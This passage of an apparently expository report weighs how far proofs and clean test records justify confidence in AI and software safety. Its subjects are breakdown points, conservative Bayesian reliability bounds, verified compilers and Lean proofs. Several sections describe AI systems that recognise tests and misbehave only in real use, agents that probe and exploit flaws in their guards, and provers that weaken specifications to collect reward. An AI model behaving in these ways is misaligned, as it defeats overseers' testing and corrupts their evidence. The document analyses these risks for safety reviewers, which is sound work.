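With γ at 5 and *a* at 80%, the first term is 0.625%, so *s* can be at most 0.375%, or about one request in 270. Taken one at a time, the three breakdown points are a γ of 10, a checker that catches 10% of harmful outputs, and different behavior on 0.9% of requests. A γ of 5 and a checker that catches half of harmful outputs together use up the entire tolerance, although each might look comfortably safe when compared with its own breakdown point.

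### Gradual and abrupt failure

The bound on the assistant's failure rate weakens gradually. If γ is 1.1 instead of 1, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.11%. The guarantee in the theorem about prover-estimator debate also weakens gradually, but much faster. In the earlier example, 95% accuracy required each condition to fail on at most one question in 25,600. If each fails on one in 2,560, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 50%, and at one in 1,280 it falls to zero, even though each condition still holds on more than 99.9% of questions.

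Other theorems guarantee nothing once a premise is even slightly false. The Bayesian guardrail's guarantee requires the true theory to be among those considered. Suppose it isn't, and the best available substitute is right about every danger but gives a 50% chance to some harmless daily event whose true chance is 51%. A rival theory gets the harmless event exactly right but wrongly treats a rare disaster as impossible. On average, each day's observation favors the rival very slightly. After 100,000 observations without a disaster, the rival's weight relative to the substitute's will typically have grown by a factor of about half a billion. The guardrail would then discard the substitute, which had the disaster's probability right, unless its threshold for keeping theories was extremely low. An error smaller than one percentage point would only delay this.

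Proofs that something never happens are just as brittle. In the Hugging Face incident, because of the registry's one unmodeled ability, a containment proof would have given no assurance, not even that escapes would be rare, since an agent that finds such an exception can use it every time.

A theorem may fail abruptly only because nobody has proved a version whose conclusion weakens gradually. Stated exactly, P1 requires the same mix of requests in testing and deployment, and a theorem that assumed this would give no information about any real deployment. The bounds with γ and δ extend the theorem to mixes that differ by a known amount. For the registry, engineers would instead have to add the exception to their model and prove containment again.

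A theorem that fails gradually can still have a breakdown point so close to zero that in practice it is little better than one that fails abruptly. For example, Cooper and colleagues reanalyzed a study that tested whether voting is habit-forming using campaigns that encouraged randomly chosen people to vote. The study assumed that the encouragement affected later elections only by getting people to vote in the first one. When Cooper and colleagues allowed for even a slight direct effect on later voting, the data no longer supported the study's main claim.

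In an invented example, encouragement raises turnout by 5 percentage points in the first election and 1 point in the next. The usual calculation, dividing 1 by 5, gives an estimate that voting once makes people 20 points more likely to vote again. But if the encouragement also had a direct effect of a single point on the second election, perhaps because a few people kept the leaflet, that small violation would explain the entire result. A reviewer can look for similar steps in a safety argument, where dividing by a small number magnifies a small error.

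### What counts as a plausible violation

People can misuse a breakdown point by treating it as a pass mark. One survey of cancer and cannabis use, *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis*, describes an E-value of 1.25 as the usual threshold for a potentially causal effect. By the E-value formula, a risk ratio of only 1.04 is enough to reach it. A hidden cause could then explain the whole association if it were 25% more common in one group and raised the risk by 25%.

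Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, warn that calculating E-values automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about hidden causes, and that other kinds of bias may still undermine the result. A later review by the same researchers (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found that few papers with E-values concluded that hidden causes threatened their results. The E-values in papers that reached this conclusion overlapped with those in papers that did not, so the E-value itself did not separate worried researchers from confident ones.

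VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people misuse E-values but reply that the alternative is often worse. Of the 69 papers without E-values that the review used for comparison, 52 apparently did not discuss hidden causes at all. VanderWeele and Mathur reject universal cut-offs and ask researchers to name the hidden causes they have in mind, compare them with measured ones, and report the E-value for the confidence interval as well as for the estimate. They also concede that even a large E-value may provide little evidence if several important causes are missing. This matters for AI systems because deployment can differ from testing in many ways at once.

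A deeper objection is that there is no scale for judging which violations are plausible. The assistant's guarantee breaks down at a γ of 10, but the calculation doesn't show whether γ will be 2 or 200. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) observes that sensitivity analysis usually requires people to judge directly how large a bias could be. *Unidentified Estimands* points out that reporting only the smallest error that would overturn a result leaves this judgment to readers, who can each apply their own standards. This helps when a company and its regulator disagree, but less so when neither has any idea how large the error could be.

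The company can at least look for a benchmark. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) adapts robustness values and benchmarking to applying a trial's result to a different population, which is similar to moving from testing to deployment. The company could calculate γ between successive months of an earlier assistant's traffic. A breakdown point of 10 would be fairly reassuring if γ had never exceeded 3, but not if γ had once reached 40 after a change in the news. However, *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a standard caution that the bias from measured variables may not indicate the bias from unmeasured ones. Past traffic also can't provide a benchmark for P3 unless someone knows when earlier systems behaved differently under test.

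Benchmarks are least useful against an opponent. Cornfield's calculation could not change the strength of Fisher's hypothetical gene, but an attacker who finds one request that makes the assistant fail can send it thousands of times, which pushes γ far beyond anything in past traffic. Total variation is the better measure here. If attackers send a share *s* of all requests and succeed every time, and everyone else's requests still resemble the test set, the failure rate is at most 0.1% + *s*. The guarantee therefore holds as long as attackers send less than 0.9% of requests. The company can try to enforce this limit by restricting how many requests each account can send, though attackers may open many accounts.

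A capable system that chose when to misbehave would be harder to deal with, because it could do great damage without coming near the breakdown point. If it failed deliberately on one request in a million, the failure rate would stay far below 1%, and the theorem's conclusion would still be true. To cover this case, the reviewer has to set a limit on total harm instead of the number of failures. If a deliberate failure can do 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the share of requests on which the system's behavior may differ shrinks from 0.9% to 0.0009%, or about one request in 111,000.

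## Combining an uncertain proof with testing

Reviewers who have a proof usually also have a record of tests in which nothing went wrong, and each kind of evidence can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Engineers who assess software for nuclear reactors and aircraft have studied this combination for decades, though mostly for programs much simpler than an AI assistant.

### Why a small doubt outweighs a strong claim

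In the early 1990s, British regulators had to decide whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its main protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, ran on software. The original requirement was that the system fail in at most one emergency in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. At one stage, some people seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could treat the weaker figure of one in 1,000 as certain.

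Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out when this is justified. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and isn't willing to say anything more. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance that the next use fails is then

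(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

When x and y are small, this is nearly x + y, so the doubt counts as much as the claimed bound. An expert who claims a bound of one in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident in it to support a conservative bound of one in 1,000. If the claim is one in a billion and the expert is 99% confident, the result is still about one in 100. Ord and colleagues applied the same calculation to risk reports that may be flawed, except that here the unknown chance of disaster given a flaw is set to 1. A reviewer who is 60% confident that the assistant fails on at most 0.1% of requests can claim, on this basis alone, only that it fails on at most about 40%.

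### When doubts can be multiplied

Sizewell B also had a second protection system, and either one could shut the reactor down. The first had about 100,000 lines of code. The second was hardwired, and so simple that engineers might plausibly claim it had no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how much confidence such a claim can add. It calls each system a channel, and calls a channel perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it is in use. Let pA be the chance that the first channel, A, fails in a given emergency, and pB the chance that the second, B, is not perfect.

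A disaster requires both channels to fail, which can't happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

We can multiply pA by pB because B is either perfect or not, and this doesn't change from one emergency to the next. If we know pA, learning that B has a flaw somewhere doesn't help us predict whether A will fail in a given emergency. With pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, the chance of disaster is at most one in 100,000.

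Multiplying the two channels' *failure* probabilities is not valid in general, because the same emergencies may be hard for both. Suppose 1% of emergencies are hard, and each channel fails in a tenth of those and never in the others. Each channel therefore fails in one emergency in 1,000. Even if their failures in hard emergencies are unrelated, both fail in one emergency in 10,000, whereas multiplying would give one in a million.

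Perfection also requires more than a valid proof, since the specification may be wrong. The channels must also share as little as possible. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers was issuing the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. The aircraft had a separate low-fuel monitor, but the design suppressed its warning unless both fuel computers had failed.

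Estimates of pA and pB may be linked too. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ C + pA × pB

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, which doubles the total in the example to two in 100,000. If engineers improved both pA and pB to one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above one in 100,000.

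In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid assuming that the estimates are independent. They multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. Someone who is 95% confident that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for pB, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. But if that is all they know, the formula from Bishop and colleagues turns the remaining 15% doubt into a failure probability of about 15%.

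For AI, channel B could be a guard that blocks dangerous actions. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) think that random testing and red-teaming give very low confidence in a machine-learned component, and recommend architectures with simple, thoroughly checked guards. This is good advice, but multiplying the two probabilities assumes that A doesn't respond to B's flaws. An agent might search its guard for weaknesses, as OpenAI's agents did with their test environment, and misbehave only if it finds one. Misbehavior would then be more likely if the guard is imperfect. If the agent always finds and exploits any flaw, the chance of disaster is pB, however rarely the agent misbehaved in tests with a sound guard.

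### What a thousand clean tests add

Even with only one channel, a reviewer can reduce the doubt by testing. A system that failed every time would fail its first test, so a single success rules out the worst case behind x + y. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for finding the worst case that remains.

Suppose the reviewer has confidence p that the system has no faults, so that its failure probability is exactly 0. If it does have faults, its failure probability is some unknown q. After n independent uses without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

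P(next use fails) = (1 − p) × q(1 − q)ⁿ / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ)

The numerator is the chance that the system has faults, gets through n uses and then fails on the next. The denominator is the chance that it gets through n uses. The worst q is close to 1/n, because the tests would almost certainly have revealed a much larger q, and a much smaller one does little harm. With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the worst q is about 0.00104, and the chance that the next use fails is 0.000039, the figure that Bishop and colleagues report. Spreading the doubt over several values of q can't make the result worse, because a ratio of averages never exceeds the largest of the separate ratios.

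Since q(1 − q)ⁿ is always less than 0.37/n, there is also a simple approximate bound:

P(next use fails) < ((1 − p) / p) × 0.37 / n

For the example, this gives 0.000041.

Without the 0.9, the same tests give no such bound. If p is 0, the formula reduces to q, which could be any value from 0 to 1. Someone certain that the system fails half the time would attribute 1,000 successes to luck and still expect the next use to fail with probability one half. To exclude such views, the reviewer must assume a prior, which is a distribution of beliefs about q before the tests. The uniform prior, which treats all values of q as equally likely, gives a probability of 1/1,002 that the next use fails, about 25 times the bound with the 0.9.

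The bound also depends on the 90% confidence being in a failure probability of exactly 0. If it were in a failure probability of at most 0.0005, the bound after 1,000 tests would be 0.000539, and further testing could never bring it below 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues suspect that experts can defend a chance of perfection more easily than a chance that the failure rate is tiny. An expert might reasonably say that a simple, formally verified program could be completely correct, but would find it hard to justify a particular tiny failure rate for a program too complicated to be faultless.

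Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show that a uniform prior is optimistic once tests succeed, although it may look cautious because its mean failure probability is one half. If the reviewer in the example spread the 10% doubt uniformly over q, the chance of failure on the next use would drop to about one in nine million, some 350 times lower than the worst case. Most of that reassurance would come from assuming that small values of q are no more likely than large ones.

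In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured how much testing such assumptions save. With a uniform prior, someone needs 4,602 uses without a failure to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of q, and took the worst case consistent with those probabilities, the requirement rose to 46,861 uses.

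The reviewer also has to decide which risk to limit. A bound of 0.000039 on the chance of failure per use allows an expected 39 failures in a million uses. If even one failure would be a catastrophe, what matters is the chance of any failure, which has a different worst case. After 1,000 clean tests, Strigini and Povyakalo's formula puts that chance at no more than 2.6% for the next 1,000 uses, but 9.9% for the next million. Over a million uses, the tests barely reduce the original 10% doubt, because a fault that appears about seven times in a million uses would probably not show up in 1,000 tests but almost certainly would in a million uses.

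A single failure invalidates the argument because it proves that the system has faults, so p becomes 0 and the worst-case failure probability returns to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength because it matches engineering practice. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers withdraw it, find the fault and start again with a new product. Salako and Muhammad show that a reviewer can still make a useful claim after a failure, but only with good prior evidence that an imperfect system would be very reliable.

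### Self-driving cars

For some systems, nobody could defend a high chance of perfection. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that self-driving cars rely on machine learning and can't be expected to be free of faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore starts with confidence in a very low death rate. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the usual statistical method, 275 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe. A reviewer who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than people would need only 69 million miles, because the odds only have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1. A reviewer who started with 10% confidence would need 476 million.

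The reduction in testing can disappear when the car moves to another city. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death. A reviewer who is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car would need about 19 million more miles there, but one who is 80% confident would need 170 million, more than twice what the first city required. The same figures apply to a new version of the software, and AI companies release new versions far more often than they could repeat such tests.

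### When tests no longer reduce the doubt

The calculation with 1,000 tests needs versions of the assistant's three premises: representative test requests (P1), a harm checker that misses nothing (P2), and the same behavior in tests as in use (P3). Weakening each premise in the formula changes the bound by very different amounts:

| Reviewer's position after 1,000 clean tests, starting with 10% doubt about the proof | Worst-case chance that the next use fails |
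|---|---|
| All three premises hold | 0.0039% |
| The checker notices half of failures | 0.0079% |
| The checker notices 1% of failures | 0.39% |
| 8% of real requests are of kinds that never appeared in testing | 0.8% |
| One point of the doubt is that the system recognizes tests and passes them all | 1.1% |
| All ten points of the doubt are of this kind | 10% |

These calculations are our own. As in the earlier bounds, we divide by the share of failures that the checker notices. The tests don't help with unfamiliar requests, but the proof does, because it covers every request if it is right. Unfamiliar requests therefore add at most 10% of 8%, or 0.8 percentage points. In the ladder of assumptions, which had no such proof, the same requests could add eight percentage points.

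More tests wouldn't improve the last two rows, because a system passes as reliably as a faultless one if it recognizes every test. The earlier reviewer, who had a 25% doubt about P3, couldn't bring the worst-case failure probability below 25% with any number of these tests.

The tests must also be independent. A thousand slightly reworded versions of one question may amount to only a few independent tests. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results in which small departures from independence had a large effect.

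### Whether AI systems recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. In a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, scores had reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

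Models also sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models, and in all of them simple classifiers could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7.

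Li and colleagues measured whether models recognize tests, not whether they behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats these as separate questions. Li and colleagues cite some evidence that the two are connected. In several experiments, researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness, and the models' safety-relevant behavior changed.

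Tests would eventually catch a deceptive system that misbehaved whenever it failed to recognize a test. Even if it missed only one test in 100, a run of 1,000 would almost certainly expose it. But a more cautious system could pass every test by misbehaving only when it was sure that it was *not* being tested. It would only need to recognize a few real situations that no tester could imitate, such as a long project with years of genuine company records. AUROC is an average over all transcripts, so a system that scores only 0.76 could still do this.

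### Where a figure like 90% could come from

Zhao and colleagues would start with the fraction of similar systems that engineers had proved free of safety faults in a similar way and that turned out, after long use, to have none. The reviewer should then lower that figure somewhat, in case the records are wrong or the new system is unlike the old ones.

Strigini and Povyakalo also suggest reasoning from the number of faults. Suppose programs of a certain kind have two faults on average before verification, and verification catches 95% of those faults. Each program then has 0.1 faults left on average, so at most 10% of the programs can have any. This would justify 90% confidence that a program has no faults, but only if someone knew both the initial average and the share of faults caught.

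Nobody can be certain how many faults a program had, or that an old one has none left. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore claim only that successful old products have failure probabilities very close to 0, which gives nearly the same bound as long as the number of uses is not too large. They acknowledge that the necessary data are not widely available. Littlewood and Rushby think the chance of imperfection could credibly be between one in 100 and one in 10,000 for a simple, thoroughly verified channel, but say that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) lists the ways formal verification can go wrong and proposes how much weight an assessor should give to each. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes checking by experiment whether such assessments lead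 to sound predictions.

Aviation has one of the best records, but it supports high confidence only that software meets its requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements; the failures were in the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. The industry achieved this record mostly through code review, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof, and engineers understood how the software worked. A reviewer can't assume the same record for a machine-learned system. Even for ordinary software, an estimate of a 90% chance of perfection has to account for the chance that the requirements were wrong.

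## Controlled tests of systems that had been proved correct

One way to check whether a proved program deserves 90% confidence is to try to break it. Since 2011, testers have tried this on a compiler, several servers and a compression program. They found faults in all of them, but none in the parts the proofs covered.

### A compiler and three distributed systems

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in the translation can make a correct program misbehave without warning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, looked for such mistakes with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong,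 so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance. The method requires every test program to have exactly one correct meaning, so much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code is there to avoid the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined.

Over three years, the testers reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, translated a comparison as if 1 were greater than 255. CompCert, whose developers had proved that its translations preserve a program's meaning, also produced wrong code, but the bugs responsible were in its unproved parts. By the time the paper was ready, the testers could find no more bugs of this kind in the latest version of CompCert.

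This is good evidence for the proofs. The same tool found mistranslations in all the other compilers, so weak testing does not explain why it found none in CompCert's proved parts. Yang and colleagues still think verified compilers need tests, partly because the proof depends on formal descriptions of C and of the processor's language, which are complicated and easy to get wrong.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The team read the code, disrupted the network and the file system while the servers were running, and checked whether bugs known from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

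| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The shim layer is unproved code that connects the proved code to the operating system and the network. Its bugs came from false assumptions about the operating system, the network or clients. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request. Sometimes only part of it had arrived, and the server crashed. A client could also hide a second command inside the name of a piece of data. The server then carried out both commands, and its later answers went to the wrong requests. Chapar's algorithm depended on a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate could replace new data with old, and a single lost message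 could permanently hide an update from some clients.

The other bugs affected what the proofs guaranteed. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once, so a server could have acted twice on a duplicated message and still satisfied the specification. Two of the bugs in IronFleet's verification tools could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with each other, although the team spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the team found many protocol errors when it reviewed known bugs in mature unproved systems. Antithesis, a software testing company, has also found bugs in programs that implement Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. Raft's design has a formal specification, but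 nobody had proved that the code in those programs followed it.

Fonseca and colleagues also emphasize that the bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines of specification, shim code and auxiliary tools, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. This is weaker evidence than the lack of protocol bugs, because they had decided not to look for bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, and so were unlikely to find many there. But it was enough to guide further testing. They built a toolkit that tests the connections between the proved code and everything else, rather than the proved code itself, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

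### A compression program in Lean

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the common compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data shorter than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip by an agent running Claude. The experimenter first deleted the theorems and documentation, because Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software many altered inputs to try to make it fail, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 malicious files based on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but they found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

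One bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. It stores this total as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program writes past the end of them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this bug, so it affected far more than lean-zip.

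The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. The archive reader uses the size that an archive lists for a file inside it without checking it against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive that lists a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash, whereas the ordinary unzip program detects the mismatch. The missing check also lets the false size reach the runtime, which exposes the runtime bug. A proof about the archive reader might have prevented attackers from reaching that bug, even though nobody knew that the trusted base contained it.

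The clean result for the proved code is impressive, but the proofs may not be the main reason for it. Lean prevents many memory faults in any program written in it, proved or not, and Claude's own assessment of the code credited Lean's type system. The archive reader had no proofs, and it also had no memory faults of its own. To find out what the proofs added, someone would have to attack a similar Lean program without proofs, much as Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on ordinary compilers. The reported results also concern crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output, which is what the theorem covers.

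We also can't turn the 105 million runs into a failure rate, because fuzzers are designed to find inputs that cause failures. This makes them better than ordinary use at finding faults, but useless for estimating how often users will meet one. If the runs had been random draws from ordinary use, we could say with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in 35 million uses.

Together, these studies found at least one fault in each of five proved systems. A reviewer should therefore hesitate to be 90% confident that a newly proved system as a whole has no faults, although that figure may be reasonable for the proved part alone. This result probably exaggerates the problem, because four of the systems were research projects or new, and people seldom publish a search that finds nothing.

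### Proofs about machine code

A proof about source code relies on the compiler and usually on a runtime. Developers can avoid having to trust either by proving facts about the finished machine code, including any parts of the runtime it contains. This used to take too much work for most programs, but AI has made it much easier.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes such libraries. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to some part of a library, called an entry point. The team turned these tests into formal statements that the program exits normally on *every* input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion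 (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, which were checked by the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks.

Fuzzing could never test every input the proofs cover, because the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. The proofs are correspondingly long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.

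The guarantee assumes a model of the computer in which the program runs on a RISC-V processor as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, and Linux behaves as the team described it. Most people who use these libraries have other processors. A compiler may translate the same source code differently for those, especially where the C standard leaves its meaning undefined, and running several threads can cause additional kinds of failure. The proofs also don't cover functions that no fuzz test reaches, and EconoTimes points out that the libraries may still have other bugs. A company relying on one of these theorems would also have to assume that its own copy of the library behaves like the RISC-V version, which it could partly check by running both on the same inputs.

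OpenNET reports that, while working on the project's proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years. A fuzzer finds a bug only if it tries an input that triggers it, but a prover can't complete the proof of a false statement, even if only an extremely unusual input makes it false.

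These bugs were in the libraries before the proofs were finished, so they don't show how many faults remain afterward. To find out, somebody would have to attack the finished programs, as Claude attacked lean-zip. Where Claude had to repair the code, the theorem applies only to the repaired version, so people who haven't installed it don't have the guarantee. The figure of 239 is not a success rate, because Claude could not prove some other entry points. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those unproved entry points, along with the proofs for programs that needed no repairs, and has invited others to check the work.

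Other teams have reduced the gap between the model and the computers people use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a whole Linux program on x86, the family of processors in most servers and many laptops. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the encryption library behind the messaging app Signal. Their proofs apply to the library's unmodified code, as translated for the ARM processors found in most phones.

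The Signal proofs contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which the kernel checks so that people don't have to. They rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define what security means, and the kernel can't check whether those lines are right. That is only 0.4% of the total, but many times the few hundred lines in which Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs. The processor description is easier to trust than a shim layer written for one prototype, because engineers can compare it with actual chips and reuse it for other programs.

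### When AI writes the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in specifications may account for a larger share of faults. Only two of Fonseca and colleagues' 16 bugs were in specifications, but experts had written those specifications by hand. AI systems now write many specifications, and *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence that these are often wrong. Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest because they work for a company that sells verification, but most of their figures come from other people's research.

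In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a widely used program that implements Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. The specification passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd. On the same benchmark, leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the actual code. In another study, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, but only 60.5% of them were faithful to the originals. Using a second model as a judge doesn't fully solve the problem. In a study of program specifications, such judges missed a quarter of the failures.

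A specification can also make a theorem true by giving it a premise that is never satisfied. To test for this, researchers asked a model to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 45.) The model's translation required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so Lean's kernel would correctly accept a proof of this theorem.

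If a proof's premises never all hold together, P(A) in the total probability formula is zero, and the proof adds no confidence in S. A reviewer can catch the most blatant cases by asking for at least one realistic example in which all the premises hold. This is worth doing when an AI system has written both the statement and the proof, because a system rewarded for finished proofs can earn the reward by weakening the statement. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but gains little confidence in a system from hearing it called formally verified, because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

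### Attacks on verified neural networks

Researchers have also attacked proofs about neural networks, which are closer to the assistant than compilers are. A typical theorem guarantees that a network's label for a particular image will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

Some verifiers prove this for a network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0 instead of 1. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find slightly altered images that a network mislabeled, although a verifier had certified that there were none. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network with a hidden switch that the verifier missed because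 of rounding. As in the Hugging Face incident, the running system could do something that the model could not. Developers can fix this by having the verifier allow for the largest possible rounding error, though it will then certify fewer images.

A repair of that kind would not stop the attack in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020), by Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein. They changed images by more than the certified amount, but smoothly, so that people hardly noticed. The network mislabeled the new images, and the verification method then certified the wrong labels. These certificates could still be valid, because they guarantee only that small changes to an image won't alter its label, whether or not the label is right. The certificates' designers wanted networks that don't change their answer when an image looks the same to a person. Nobody knows how to define that formally, so the designers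 used a limit on how far each pixel may change.

The assistant's theorem has a similar problem, because "harmful" is even harder to define than "looks the same". Yang and colleagues could count faults because the C standard gave each test program one correct result, and anyone can see when lean-zip crashes. If two careful reviewers disagree about whether a reply is harmful, there may be no standard that settles it. Testers then couldn't tell whether they had found a fault in the proved part, a fault in the specification or no fault at all. A compression library also behaves the same whether or not a fuzzer is running it, so none of these experiments tested anything like P3.

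## The record of proofs in use

Cryptographers have relied on conditional guarantees since the 1970s, in systems that criminals and governments have strong reasons to attack. AI systems have no comparable record, so cryptography is the best available evidence of how well the premises of such guarantees hold up over decades of use.

### How a security reduction works

A security reduction is a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard. Michael Rabin gave an early example in 1979. In his scheme, the recipient multiplies two large secret primes to get a public number n, and a sender encrypts a message m as the remainder when m² is divided by n. To read the message, an eavesdropper has to find a square root modulo n.

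Anyone with a program that could find such roots could use it to factor n. They would choose a random r and give the program only the remainder of r² when divided by n. This remainder usually has four square roots, and nothing in the input shows which one they started from. Half the time the program returns a root s that is neither r nor n − r, and then s − r shares exactly one of the two primes with n. For example, if n = 77 and r = 10, then r² is 100, which leaves remainder 23. If the program returns 45, whose square also leaves 23, then 45 − 10 = 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77.

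The theorem assumes that nobody can factor n in feasible time. Nobody has proved this, and the evidence for it is that many capable people have tried to factor such numbers and failed.

A reduction also depends on a security model, a formal description of what attackers can do and what counts as a break. In Rabin's case, the attacker only listens. An attacker who can also get a server to decrypt messages they choose can use the reduction as an attack, by sending r² and using the answer to factor n.

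### WPA2 and the missing step

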